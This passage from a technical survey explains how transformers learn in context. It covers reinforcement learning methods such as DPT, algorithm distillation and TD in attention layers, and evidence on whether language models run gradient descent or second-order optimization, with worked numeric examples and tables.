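The trained network explores even though no label in this training set demonstrates exploration. With five arms and an empty context, each arm is equally likely to be the best, so the network minimizes its average loss by giving each a probability of one fifth. In a new task, it draws its actions from these probabilities, so it tries different arms. As payoffs accumulate in the context, the probabilities concentrate on the arms that could still be best. This is close to Thompson sampling, and Lee and colleagues prove that under certain conditions DPT is equivalent to a general form of it.

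DPT was trained on five-armed bandits with average payoffs between 0 and 1 and contexts of up to 500 pulls. It explored about as well as hand-written algorithms. When it had to choose an arm using only a fixed set of earlier pulls, it matched Thompson sampling and clearly did better than picking the arm with the highest average, a method that a few lucky pulls can mislead. In another experiment, the payoffs of different arms depended on shared hidden features, so pulling one arm gave information about others. DPT learned to explore as efficiently as an algorithm designed for such problems and given the features, even though the algorithm that collected its training data did not use this structure.

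The labels can be hard to obtain, however. For a simulated bandit the designers can look up the best arm, but for harder problems they may first have to solve every training task with another algorithm. DPT also depends on the variety of its contexts. In *In-Context Curiosity*, Yang and Chen (2025) found that DPT's regret rose as bandit payoffs became noisier, most steeply when an expert-like policy had collected the training data. In such data the arm that appears most often is usually the best one, which can teach the network to settle on an arm too soon. They added a term to the loss that favours arms whose payoffs a second network predicts badly. This slowed the rise in regret, but the benefit faded in the noisiest bandits, and the method needs the true average payoffs during training.

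Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, generated records of improving behaviour from a policy that was not learning. They took a finished policy and, at each step, replaced its action with a random one with probability ε. They started with ε = 1, which gives purely random behaviour, and lowered it slightly after each action until it reached 0, so the resulting record resembles a learning history. Transformers trained on such records learned in context to find new goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door. The transformers cannot have copied the source's learning algorithm, because no learning algorithm generated the records.

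Zisman and colleagues then stopped lowering ε early, so that even the best behaviour in the data reached only 40% of the optimal performance in Dark Room and 50% in the other two environments. The trained networks went well beyond it:

| Environment | Best policy in the data | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The networks may have continued the trend of improvement past the point where the data ended. In the two grid environments, a simpler possibility is that they did better than the data by filtering out noise. The underlying policy there knew the location of the goal, and adding random actions spreads errors evenly over all directions, so the correct move remains the most common one in every state. Data from a policy with systematic errors would be a harder test.

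### Histories too long for the context

Laskin and colleagues named long episodes as the main limitation of their method. A context of several episodes is practical when an episode lasts 20 or 50 steps, but episodes in many tasks last thousands. The usual remedy is to drop the oldest steps, but the agent then loses whatever it learned from them.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, compress old steps instead of dropping them. Their transformer chooses actions using the latest steps and a long-term memory z, which is a short list of vectors. When the space for recent steps is full, a second transformer condenses them, together with the existing memory, into a candidate c of the same size as z. The memory then changes according to

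z ← (1 − g) ⊙ z + g ⊙ (c + δ)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. The gate g, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, sets how much of each old entry the update overwrites, and δ is a learned correction. Training shapes all these parts through the prediction of the source algorithm's actions. The design brings back something like the fixed-size hidden state of RL².

To test this memory, Ma and colleagues added a delay to the middle of a bandit task. The player makes 50 pulls, then takes random actions and receives zero rewards during the delay, and then makes 50 more pulls on the same machines. UCB, the source algorithm, left its counts unchanged during the delay. They trained each network on 1,000 bandits with a delay of 50 steps and tested it on 100 new ones with delays from 0 to 200 steps.

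Without a delay, every network imitated UCB well. With a delay, a standard distilled transformer with a context of 50 steps lost its record of the early pulls and had to explore again. A transformer with a context of 300 steps handled the delay of 50 steps it had seen in training but got much worse at 100 and 200. Its context could hold even the longest test, so it had the information it needed, but it probably had not learned to use histories longer than those in its training. Recurrent algorithm distillation matched UCB at delays of 100 and 200 steps, using about a sixth of the long-context transformer's computation per action.

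On simulated robot-arm tasks, the new method generally matched or beat ordinary distillation while using 7% of the computation. In Dark Key-to-Door, it beat ordinary distillation but earned less than DPT, which had optimal actions as labels. Ma and colleagues say its main limitation is unstable training, because the outer loop has to trace errors back through many rounds of compression. In the delayed bandit, it also trained more slowly than the other networks.

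### Is it only imitation?

The loss in all these methods measures only how well predicted actions match recorded ones, but a further experiment by Laskin and colleagues is strong evidence that the networks do more than repeat the behaviour in their context. They filled the context in advance with episodes from source agents on new Dark Room tasks, at stages from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-only network improved slightly on the policy it received and then stayed at about that level. The distilled network improved every policy until it was nearly optimal, and did so faster when the initial policy was better.

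A more serious form of the objection is that the network does learn, but only as well as its data allow. In each of the results that appear to contradict this, including the faster learning from shortened records and the doubled score in noisy Dark Room, the data contained the better behaviour in some form. The shortened records still ended with good policies, the noisy records came from a policy that had information about the goal, and DPT's labels were optimal. The networks found new ways to reach good behaviour and combined information as no one had demonstrated, but none of them discovered a good policy from data that contained no sign of one.

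Son, Lee and Kim (2025) argue in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* that imitators also inherit the slow learning of their source algorithms. Many source algorithms deliberately limit how far the policy can change in one update, so an agent may repeat a poor action many times after its experience has shown a better one. A network that accurately predicts the agent's actions will repeat the poor ones too.

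Their remedy is to train the transformer to predict not only actions but also their consequences: the next observation, the immediate reward and the total reward for the rest of the episode. In a new task, a search procedure generates several candidate actions, uses these predictions to estimate where each would lead, and picks the most promising. The predicted consequences depend on the environment, not on how quickly the source agent learned, so the search can depart from the source's behaviour. People wrote this planning procedure, and training supplied the model of the environment that it uses, whereas in Wang and colleagues' two-step task model-based behaviour appeared without anyone programming it.

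Son and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robot-arm tasks with new positions of objects and goals. Their strongest version built on the In-Context Decision Transformer, a related imitation method in which each high-level decision guides several actions. These are its success rates in percent, with two different source algorithms, PPO and SAC:

| Source | Planning | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg |
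|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | 100 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 76 |
| PPO | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| SAC | no | 85 | 65 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| SAC | yes | 85 | 69 | 20 | 3 | 3 |

Planning helped when the source was PPO, but the choice of source made a far larger difference. Son and colleagues had not tuned SAC for these tasks and warn that its results may understate what it can do. The table is still good evidence for the serious form of the objection, because the network learned poorly when it had poor records to imitate, even with planning.

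Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, train a network on mediocre data by having it imitate the better actions more strongly. They weight each recorded action in the loss by exp(A/η), where A, the advantage, is an estimate of how much more reward the action brings than the recorded policy's average, and η sets how strongly the weights differ. With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average action, and one with an advantage of −1 counts about a third as much. Additional transformers estimate A, because a few episodes from one task are too few to judge its actions reliably.

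In Dark Room, Dong and colleagues trained a network without full learning histories or optimal labels, using episodes that earned less than 30% of the optimal reward on average. On new goals, the network started out worse than both algorithm distillation and DPT but overtook them within 40 episodes. An unweighted version did poorly. But the training episodes mixed random actions with those of an optimal policy so that the right actions would occur in the data. Dong and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a network could infer near-optimal actions from random behaviour alone.

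In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* (January 2026), Berkes, Taboga and colleagues still described existing methods as either unable to improve beyond their training distribution or dependent on near-optimal data. They train a group of networks to make a first estimate of each action's value, then correct this estimate with a Bayesian formula as results from the new task come in. An upper-confidence rule, written by people rather than learned, chooses the actions so that the agent keeps testing uncertain options even when the first estimates are bad. Using this rule let them prove that regret grows at the slowest possible rate even after training on suboptimal data alone.

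## Which algorithm does a transformer run when it learns from examples in its context?

In algorithm distillation, a transformer is trained to imitate the actions of another learning algorithm. GPT-3 was not trained this way, yet it also improved when its context contained worked examples. Tracing how such a large model gets from the examples to an answer is hard, so researchers first studied small transformers on a task with well-known, good algorithms.

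### Linear regression as a test bed

Shivam Garg and colleagues set the task in 2022, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reused their set-up. Each problem has a hidden list of 20 random numbers, w*. An input x is another such list, and its answer is the dot product y = w*·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The transformer receives up to 40 inputs with their answers, and predicts each answer from its input and the pairs before it. Every problem has a new w*, so remembering old problems doesn't help. Hochreiter and colleagues used the same design in 2001, with an LSTM instead of a transformer.

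Several textbook algorithms solve such problems, and each produces a different pattern of errors. Ordinary least squares uses one formula, ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, to find the weights with the smallest squared error, where the rows of X are the inputs and y lists the answers. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ for large weights, ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, which helps when the answers are noisy. Gradient descent approaches the least-squares solution in small steps.

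The best-known proposal is that a transformer runs gradient descent on the examples while its own weights stay frozen. This can mean that weights that implement gradient descent exist, that training finds them, or that language models trained on text work this way. The evidence for each is very different.

### One gradient step in one layer of attention

A transformer represents each item in its context as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In an attention layer, fixed weight matrices turn each vector eᵢ into a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a query qᵢ. The dot product kᵢ·qⱼ sets how much position i contributes to position j. Standard transformers pass these scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention leaves the softmax out and updates each vector by

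eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·qⱼ)

where P is one more weight matrix. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this formula can carry out a step of gradient descent.

Take a model that predicts w·x, and measure its loss on N examples as L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². The slope of this loss is

∇L(w) = (1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the slope is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and one step of size η gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

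w·x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

The right-hand side does not contain w. It is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the new one, and linear attention computes sums of exactly this kind. To get this one, put each example into a single vector (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the new input into (x, 0). Let the keys and queries keep only the x part, let the values keep only the y part, and set P to η/N. (The published construction carries a minus sign, which the output layer reverses.)

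Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η = 0.4, so η/N = 0.2. Gradient descent computes w = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2 and predicts 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer computes the scores 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, multiplies each answer by its score, and adds the results to get 2×3 + 4×6 = 30. It then multiplies by 0.2, which also gives 6.

One step was enough here because η happened to suit the data. With η = 0.2, the first step gives w = 1 and a prediction of only 3. But the layer also updates the examples by subtracting w's prediction from each answer. The answers 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, and a second layer that applies the same formula to them adds 1.5 to the prediction. Each further layer can take another step.

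### What training finds

Training does not necessarily find such weights. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with a hand-built layer whose only adjustable number was the step size η. The two layers made almost the same predictions and responded in almost the same way to small changes in the input. After correcting for scale, the researchers could average the trained and hand-built weights without increasing the loss. This is stronger evidence than matching outputs, since different algorithms can give the same answers. It also agrees with a proof by Arvind Mahankali and colleagues, reported by Fu and colleagues, that one step of gradient descent is the best solution for a single layer of this kind.

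The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. When the researchers scaled the inputs beyond the training range, the error of both layers rose quickly and by the same amount. The learned rule has a general form, but its step size fits only the task distribution. In the worked example, suppose η is still 0.4 but the examples are (2, 4) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule with larger inputs. One step now gives w = 0.2 × (4×2 + 6×3) = 5.2, so the prediction for 3 is 15.6 instead of 6.

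Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with GD++, which transforms the inputs before each step by x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x, with the inputs now as the columns of X. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. A single value of γ was enough for a network that applied one layer twice. A five-layer network needed a separate η and γ for each layer. Its predictions then agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++, but averaging the weights no longer worked, so the evidence for deeper networks comes from their behaviour.

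Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues studied preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the slope by a matrix to take longer steps in directions where the loss is flat. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they proved that a transformer at its optimum performs one step of this method, and showed that each layer in a stack can perform one step.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues studied the same question in parallel, using a more complicated construction that needed several layers for one step. According to *Context Collapse*, they showed that trained transformers can emulate both gradient descent and ridge regression. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) adds that only the smaller models behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones came close to ordinary least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also probed their networks, testing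 whether quantities used by a known algorithm could be read from the internal activity. The results pointed to step-by-step optimization in the upper layers.

All these experiments used tasks that were easier than language in some way. The hand-built layer needs each input and its answer in the same vector, whereas text arrives one piece at a time. When von Oswald and colleagues supplied inputs and answers separately, a two-layer network still performed as well as one gradient step, but training took about ten times as long. Shortly before the error dropped, the first layer's output at each position began to depend on the neighbouring position. The researchers concluded that this layer copies each answer next to its input and that the second layer then performs the gradient step. The network could not learn to copy without a softmax in the first layer.

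In a later paper, also from 2023, von Oswald and colleagues moved closer to language modelling by training a transformer to predict the next item of a sequence. Each item was a fixed linear function of the one before, plus noise, so the earlier items served as examples of that function. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm found in that paper as preconditioning combined with gradient descent. In their earlier paper, von Oswald and colleagues had already called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, a term from 2019 for learned networks that run their own optimization procedure.

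### Faster than gradient descent

Fu and colleagues argue that deep transformers learn an algorithm much closer to second-order methods than to gradient descent. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss, while second-order methods also use its curvature to determine how far to step in each direction.

Their main comparison is with a form of Newton's method that gradually improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX:

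M ← 2M − MSM, with ŵ = MXᵀy

In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), S = 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy = 10. If both methods start from w = 1, their predictions for the input 3 approach the right answer, 6, at different speeds:

| Estimate | Gradient descent, η = 0.2 | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 2 | 4.500 | 4.500 |
| 3 | 5.250 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5 | 5.813 | 6.000 |

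Gradient descent halves the error at every step, while Newton's method squares the relative error, taking it from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention. They then fitted a new output stage to each layer to read out its prediction, leaving all other weights unchanged. For each layer, they found how many Newton iterations and how many gradient steps gave errors most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

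In a harder version of the task, the inputs had a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, because a step size small enough for the steep directions makes almost no progress in the flat ones. The transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, as before. Since these directions changed from problem to problem, the network had to work out the curvature from the examples in its context rather than rely on one fixed preconditioner stored during training.

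This is good evidence about speed, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. Fu and colleagues found an equally regular match with BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, and they claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. But their construction performs one iteration per layer and the trained network advanced by about three, so the proof doesn't describe what the trained network does.

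They later added a note about a reply by Max Vladymyrov, one of the researchers behind the original gradient descent paper, and his colleagues, which showed that a variant of gradient descent can approximate the inverse implicitly and converge as fast as a second-order method. The two accounts therefore agree that deep transformers correct for curvature and that plain gradient descent is too slow to explain their behavior.

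The architecture also influenced which rule emerged. When Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM the same way, it also learned in context, but with much larger errors. It was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, as gradient descent is when it processes one example at a time. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network with limited memory has to learn in roughly this way, while a transformer can go back to every example.

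### Softmax attention and similarity

The one-layer construction used attention without the softmax and predicted numbers, while language models use softmax attention and choose among discrete words. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extended the argument to a setting somewhat closer to language models. In its task, a context contains 100 points on a sphere, each labelled with one of five classes, and the network has to label a new point. Every context has its own hidden class centres, and a point belongs to the class with the nearest centre.

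For this task, one gradient step from zero gives the classes the scores (η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x), where yᵢ is now a list with a 1 for the example's class and 0 for the others. Softmax attention replaces the dot product by a kernel, a measure of similarity:

k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones, and its width σ determines what counts as near. The softmax also divides by the sum of the kernel values, which works like a step size that shrinks when many examples lie close to the new point. Dragutinović and colleagues call the result kernel gradient descent with a context-adaptive learning rate. With only the width and an overall step size as parameters, this algorithm closely reproduced a trained layer's predictions. Training had adjusted the width to the task, which mattered most for accuracy. The adaptive step size mainly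 made the network's confidence more appropriate.

Most networks gave weight to the examples nearest the new point and copied their labels, but the same training sometimes produced networks that gave weight to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The designers' choice of architecture, loss and tasks did not determine which of the two strategies a network would learn.

The formula can also be described without gradient descent, as a sum of the example labels that gives more weight to examples similar to the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues had already pointed out the link. For a single step from zero, the two descriptions refer to the same computation, so no experiment can distinguish them. They differ when there are several steps, because gradient descent then works on the errors left by earlier steps, while kernel smoothing uses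 only the labels. Evidence that a language model runs gradient descent would therefore have to show later layers correcting such errors.

### The dispute about language models

Damai Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that real language models also learn in context by gradient descent. They reported that putting examples in a model's context had a similar effect to fine-tuning the model on the same examples.

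Shen and colleagues object that results about regression are limited evidence about language models. The small transformers in those studies were trained only on input-answer pairs, while language models are trained on ordinary text. They also note that the hand-built key and query matrices consist almost entirely of zeros. To match the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The objection about zeros is weak because the construction is not unique. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match it, and matrices with few zeros can have a product with many zeros.

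Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities changed considerably. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent does depend on order if it processes the examples one by one, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. But Shen and colleagues had also tested two order-dependent variants, and in-context learning was clearly more sensitive to order than either.

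Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the one to eight examples it had seen in context and compared the ten most probable next tokens (words or word pieces). Fine-tuning and in-context learning shared far fewer of these tokens than two orderings of the same examples did. But two fine-tuning runs with different settings usually shared few tokens as well, which weakens the overlap result as evidence that the two methods differ. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached only 42% accuracy in sorting news articles by topic, and in-context learning generally did better. With 512 examples, fine-tuning reached 69%. Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison while changing only one matrix in a middle or deep layer, in case the gradient steps apply to a small part of the model, but they could not test every part where this might happen.

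Deutch and colleagues re-examined Dai and colleagues' evidence. The original measure compared the direction in which the examples changed each attention layer's output with the direction in which fine-tuning changed it. It rescaled the outputs before subtracting them, and Deutch and colleagues calculated that this rescaling can give even two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. They removed the rescaling and repeated the test on models with random weights, which cannot learn in context. These untrained models scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained model scored higher on three of the five. So at most a small part of the similarity comes from what the model has learned.

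Deutch and colleagues also found a reason to expect in-context learning and fine-tuning to differ. When a model reads examples, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on the layers above it, because the error signal travels back from the output. They tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only its own output. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, where 1 would mean identical directions. They still consider these scores low.

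Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "gradient descent". In the regression work, it means fitting a small model, such as w·x, that exists only in the network's activations. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model's own weights. The criticisms leave little support for this stronger claim. Some layers of a language model may still fit a small internal model, but results on regression alone cannot establish this.

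### Copying and looking up

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described another mechanism, the induction head, which they found in language models. An induction head is a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the name Ada appears again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. An earlier layer has to supply information about which token came before each position. Von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer network has a similar copying layer, and they suggest that induction heads could be a special case of learning by gradient descent.

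However, a head that only copies could not produce 6 in the regression example, where the answers in the context are 2 and 4. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning in small models, and as a hypothesis for most of it in large ones.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces a more flexible mechanism in three language models with three to four billion weights each: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt contained up to twelve sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model could not have learned the right answer from its training text.

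In Gao and Gao's account, the models build a small lookup table inside the prompt. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the position of the label that follows it. That position then holds the class as a key and the label as its value. When the new sentence arrives, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match. Gao and Gao describe these heads as induction heads that match on a class instead of a repeated word.

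They tested each part by running a model on two prompts that differed in one respect and copying internal activity from one run into the other. When the labels were swapped, copying only the values at the label positions in nine upper layers of Qwen3-4B produced 86% of the change in the answer. When a sentence was replaced with one from the other class, the effect went through the keys instead. Replacing it with a different sentence from the same class made almost no difference, so the lookup used the sentence's class rather than its wording.

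Other parts of the circuit control when and how the lookup happens. A signal that some label has occurred more than once turns the lookup on. The right label came out about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The signal works by drawing attention away from the first position in the prompt, where the heads otherwise put their unused attention. This effect is much weaker in Llama. About two dozen other heads lower the probability of the most recent label, and switching them off makes the model favour that label. This may help explain the sensitivity to order that Shen and colleagues measured, although they used a different model.

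Since the lookup uses a softmax, Gao and Gao could try to predict it with a formula. If n of the N labels in the prompt match the new sentence, the share of a head's attention that goes to them should be

m = n eᴸ / (n eᴸ + (N − n) + c)

where L measures how strongly the head prefers a match, and c covers everything else in the prompt. After fitting the two constants L and c to each head on prompts with twelve examples, they predicted its attention on prompts with one example per class. The typical error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. On prompts with eighteen examples the formula failed, with typical errors of 0.15 and 0.13, and its predictions were too high for more than nine heads in ten. Each head turned out to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, and extra examples only divided it further. Even with a detailed account of the mechanism, then, the researchers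 could not predict how it would respond to a prompt half as long again.

The circuit works as a similarity-weighted vote, so its lookup could also be counted as one step of kernel gradient descent. But its values are labels rather than remaining errors, so it shows no sign of repeated gradient steps. Gao and Gao studied only how models classify sentences into a few classes, using models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and other tasks may depend on other mechanisms.

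Their results also bear on a question that Brown and colleagues left open with GPT-3, whether a model learns a new task or recognizes one it already knows. The lookup could pair labels with classes in a new way, but only when the model already distinguished those classes. Some rules, such as labeling a word by its third letter, never worked however many examples the prompt contained, because the model did not represent these features in a form that the lookup could use. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing keys into the label positions by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

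## Which reinforcement learning algorithm runs inside a network that learns from reward?

In the regression experiments, the context included the correct answer for every example. A reinforcement learning agent sees only the reward at each step, and a reward may come long after the action that led to it. Many textbook algorithms handle this delay with temporal-difference learning, so researchers looked for that method first.

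### Learning values one step at a time

The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy:

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent could estimate this value by waiting until the end and adding up the rewards. Temporal-difference learning, or TD, instead corrects the estimate V(s) after every step, and uses its own estimate for the next state s′ in place of the rewards it has not yet seen:

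δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The TD error δ is the same kind of reward prediction error that neuroscientists connect with dopamine.

Suppose an agent always passes through states A, B and C, and receives a reward of 1 only when it leaves C. With γ = 0.8, the true values are 0.64, 0.8 and 1. The estimates start at zero, and α is 0.5.

| Journey | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C | New V(A) | New V(B) | New V(C) |
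|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.875 |

On the third journey, the agent reaches B, whose estimate is 0.2. It then moves to C, whose estimate is 0.75, and receives no reward. The observed reward plus the discounted estimate for C is 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the error is 0.4. Adding half of this error raises V(B) to 0.4. Information about the reward moves back one state per journey and reaches A only on the third. The agent could get the same result by recording a single journey and going over it three times, which is called batch TD.

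### TD in the layers of a transformer

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a transformer can go over its context in this way, making one TD update per layer. Their construction adapts the one for gradient descent and, like it, uses linear attention.

Each state has a list of features φ(s), and its estimated value is w·φ(s). The context stores each transition as one vector with three parts: φ(s), γφ(s′) and the reward r. A layer changes only the reward part. For transition j among n transitions, the new content is

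rⱼ + (α/n) Σᵢ rᵢ φ(sᵢ)·(γφ(s′ⱼ) − φ(sⱼ))

One batch TD step from zero gives w = (α/n) Σᵢ rᵢφ(sᵢ), so the expression equals rⱼ + γw·φ(s′ⱼ) − w·φ(sⱼ), which is the TD error under the new estimates. Each later layer applies the same formula to the latest errors, which adds another TD step to w. One more vector accumulates the value estimate for the state the user asks about.

In this example, the context is one journey through A, B and C, each state has its own feature, and α/n is 0.5. The reward parts start as 0, 0 and 1. They are 0, 0.4 and 0.5 after one layer and 0.16, 0.4 and 0.25 after two, as in the error columns of the table. A two-layer network of this kind would still assign A a value of zero, no matter how many such journeys its context contained.

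Wang and colleagues then tested whether training produces these weights. They generated random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test environment, and trained a transformer that applied one layer three times. The outer loop also used TD, with accurate value estimates as its only objective, and could change every weight. After training on 4,000 chains, the weights averaged over 30 runs closely matched the construction, apart from scale.

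Wang and colleagues proved that the same architecture can also run other evaluation algorithms, such as the residual gradient method, which reduces the error by adjusting V(s′) as well as V(s). Training consistently produced TD instead, but only when the tasks varied enough. TD did not emerge if all tasks shared the same transition probabilities or the same features.

### More updates than layers

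The number of layers limits how many updates this design can make. Language models get around a similar limit with chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back before they answer. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, applied chain of thought to a single layer of linear attention. At each step the layer generates a new vector w, which joins the context as the starting point for the next step. They proved that each generated step equals one batch TD update. In the example, information about the reward would reach A after three generated steps instead of three layers.

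Each reasoning step shrinks the error by at least a constant factor until it reaches a floor, which depends on how much experience the context holds. The bound on this floor, measured as a squared error, roughly halves when the recorded trajectory doubles in length. The "thoughts" in this model are lists of numbers in a fixed format, so we can infer little from the proof about reasoning in words.

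Linear attention is also a simplification of the softmax attention in ordinary transformers. For softmax attention, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, found a construction that runs a variant of TD they call weighted softmax TD. It changes each state's estimate by a weighted average of all the TD errors in the context, with more weight on transitions from similar states. If the weights are too spread out, errors from other states distort the estimate. Their convergence proof therefore requires each state to place more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention on its own transitions. With γ = 0.9, that is more than 95%, so the attention has to work almost like a lookup table. In their experiments, attention became concentrated during training, and the signs of the TD formula appeared in the weights only afterward.

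### From evaluating a policy to improving it

All these networks evaluate a fixed policy. To improve a policy, an agent also has to compare actions, so it estimates q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. It can then choose the action with the highest estimate, gather new experience and evaluate the resulting policy.

SARSA and Q-learning are two TD methods that differ in how they value the next state. Suppose an agent receives no reward, reaches a state with two actions whose estimated values are 1 and 0, and then takes the worse action. SARSA's target is 0 because it uses the value of the action taken, while Q-learning's target is 0.8 because it uses the value of the best available action, discounted by γ = 0.8. Q-learning can therefore learn a good policy from the records of a bad one, if the records cover enough states and actions. A third method, actor-critic, keeps a separate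 policy and makes an action more probable when a positive TD error follows it.

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) constructed a single layer of linear attention that performs an exact SARSA or actor-critic update. For SARSA, the context holds a stretch of recent transitions and the current weights w, and the layer outputs the updated weights.

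Q-learning is harder because the network must find a maximum before it can compute the error. Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, use two layers. The first uses softmax attention to average the values of the possible next actions, giving more weight to higher values. The second computes the update with linear attention. Lowering the temperature τ brings the average closer to the maximum. For actions worth 1 and 0, the average is 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.2. But a lower temperature can also require more training. In the worst case, with a fixed step size, the number of outer-loop steps grows as 1/τ⁵, so halving the temperature multiplies it by 32.

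In tests on unseen tasks, both kinds of network performed about as well as the algorithms they were built to run. Liang and Lai trained theirs on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions each. On 100 new tasks, the results were close to those of SARSA and actor-critic themselves. The frozen SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task very different from its training tasks. Like the transformer that imitated UCB, it had learned a rule that does not depend on the task distribution.

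However, the network runs only part of the learning process. In Liang and Lai's experiments, a hand-written program uses the new w to choose actions, adds random exploration, records 20 steps and assembles the next context. For the actor-critic network, the program also computes a derivative of the policy in advance and supplies it as input. When Liang and Lai supplied raw features instead, training no longer recovered the exact update. Mo and colleagues likewise provide the features of every possible next action and fix in advance which parts of the context can attend to which others.

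### Does training reach these weights?

Each of these constructions is a proof that a transformer can represent the algorithm exactly, or in the case of Q-learning a close approximation with τ above zero. The results about training are weaker and rest on narrower assumptions:

| Source and inner algorithm | Architecture in the training proof | Tasks | Training goal | What is proved about training |
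|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: TD | One linear layer | Random, with symmetric random features | Accurate values | Weights that enter a set containing the TD solution never leave it |
| Xie and colleagues: TD by chain of thought | One linear layer, most weights fixed | Trajectories from one process under one policy | Values that TD would leave unchanged | The TD weights reach the lowest possible loss as steps increase |
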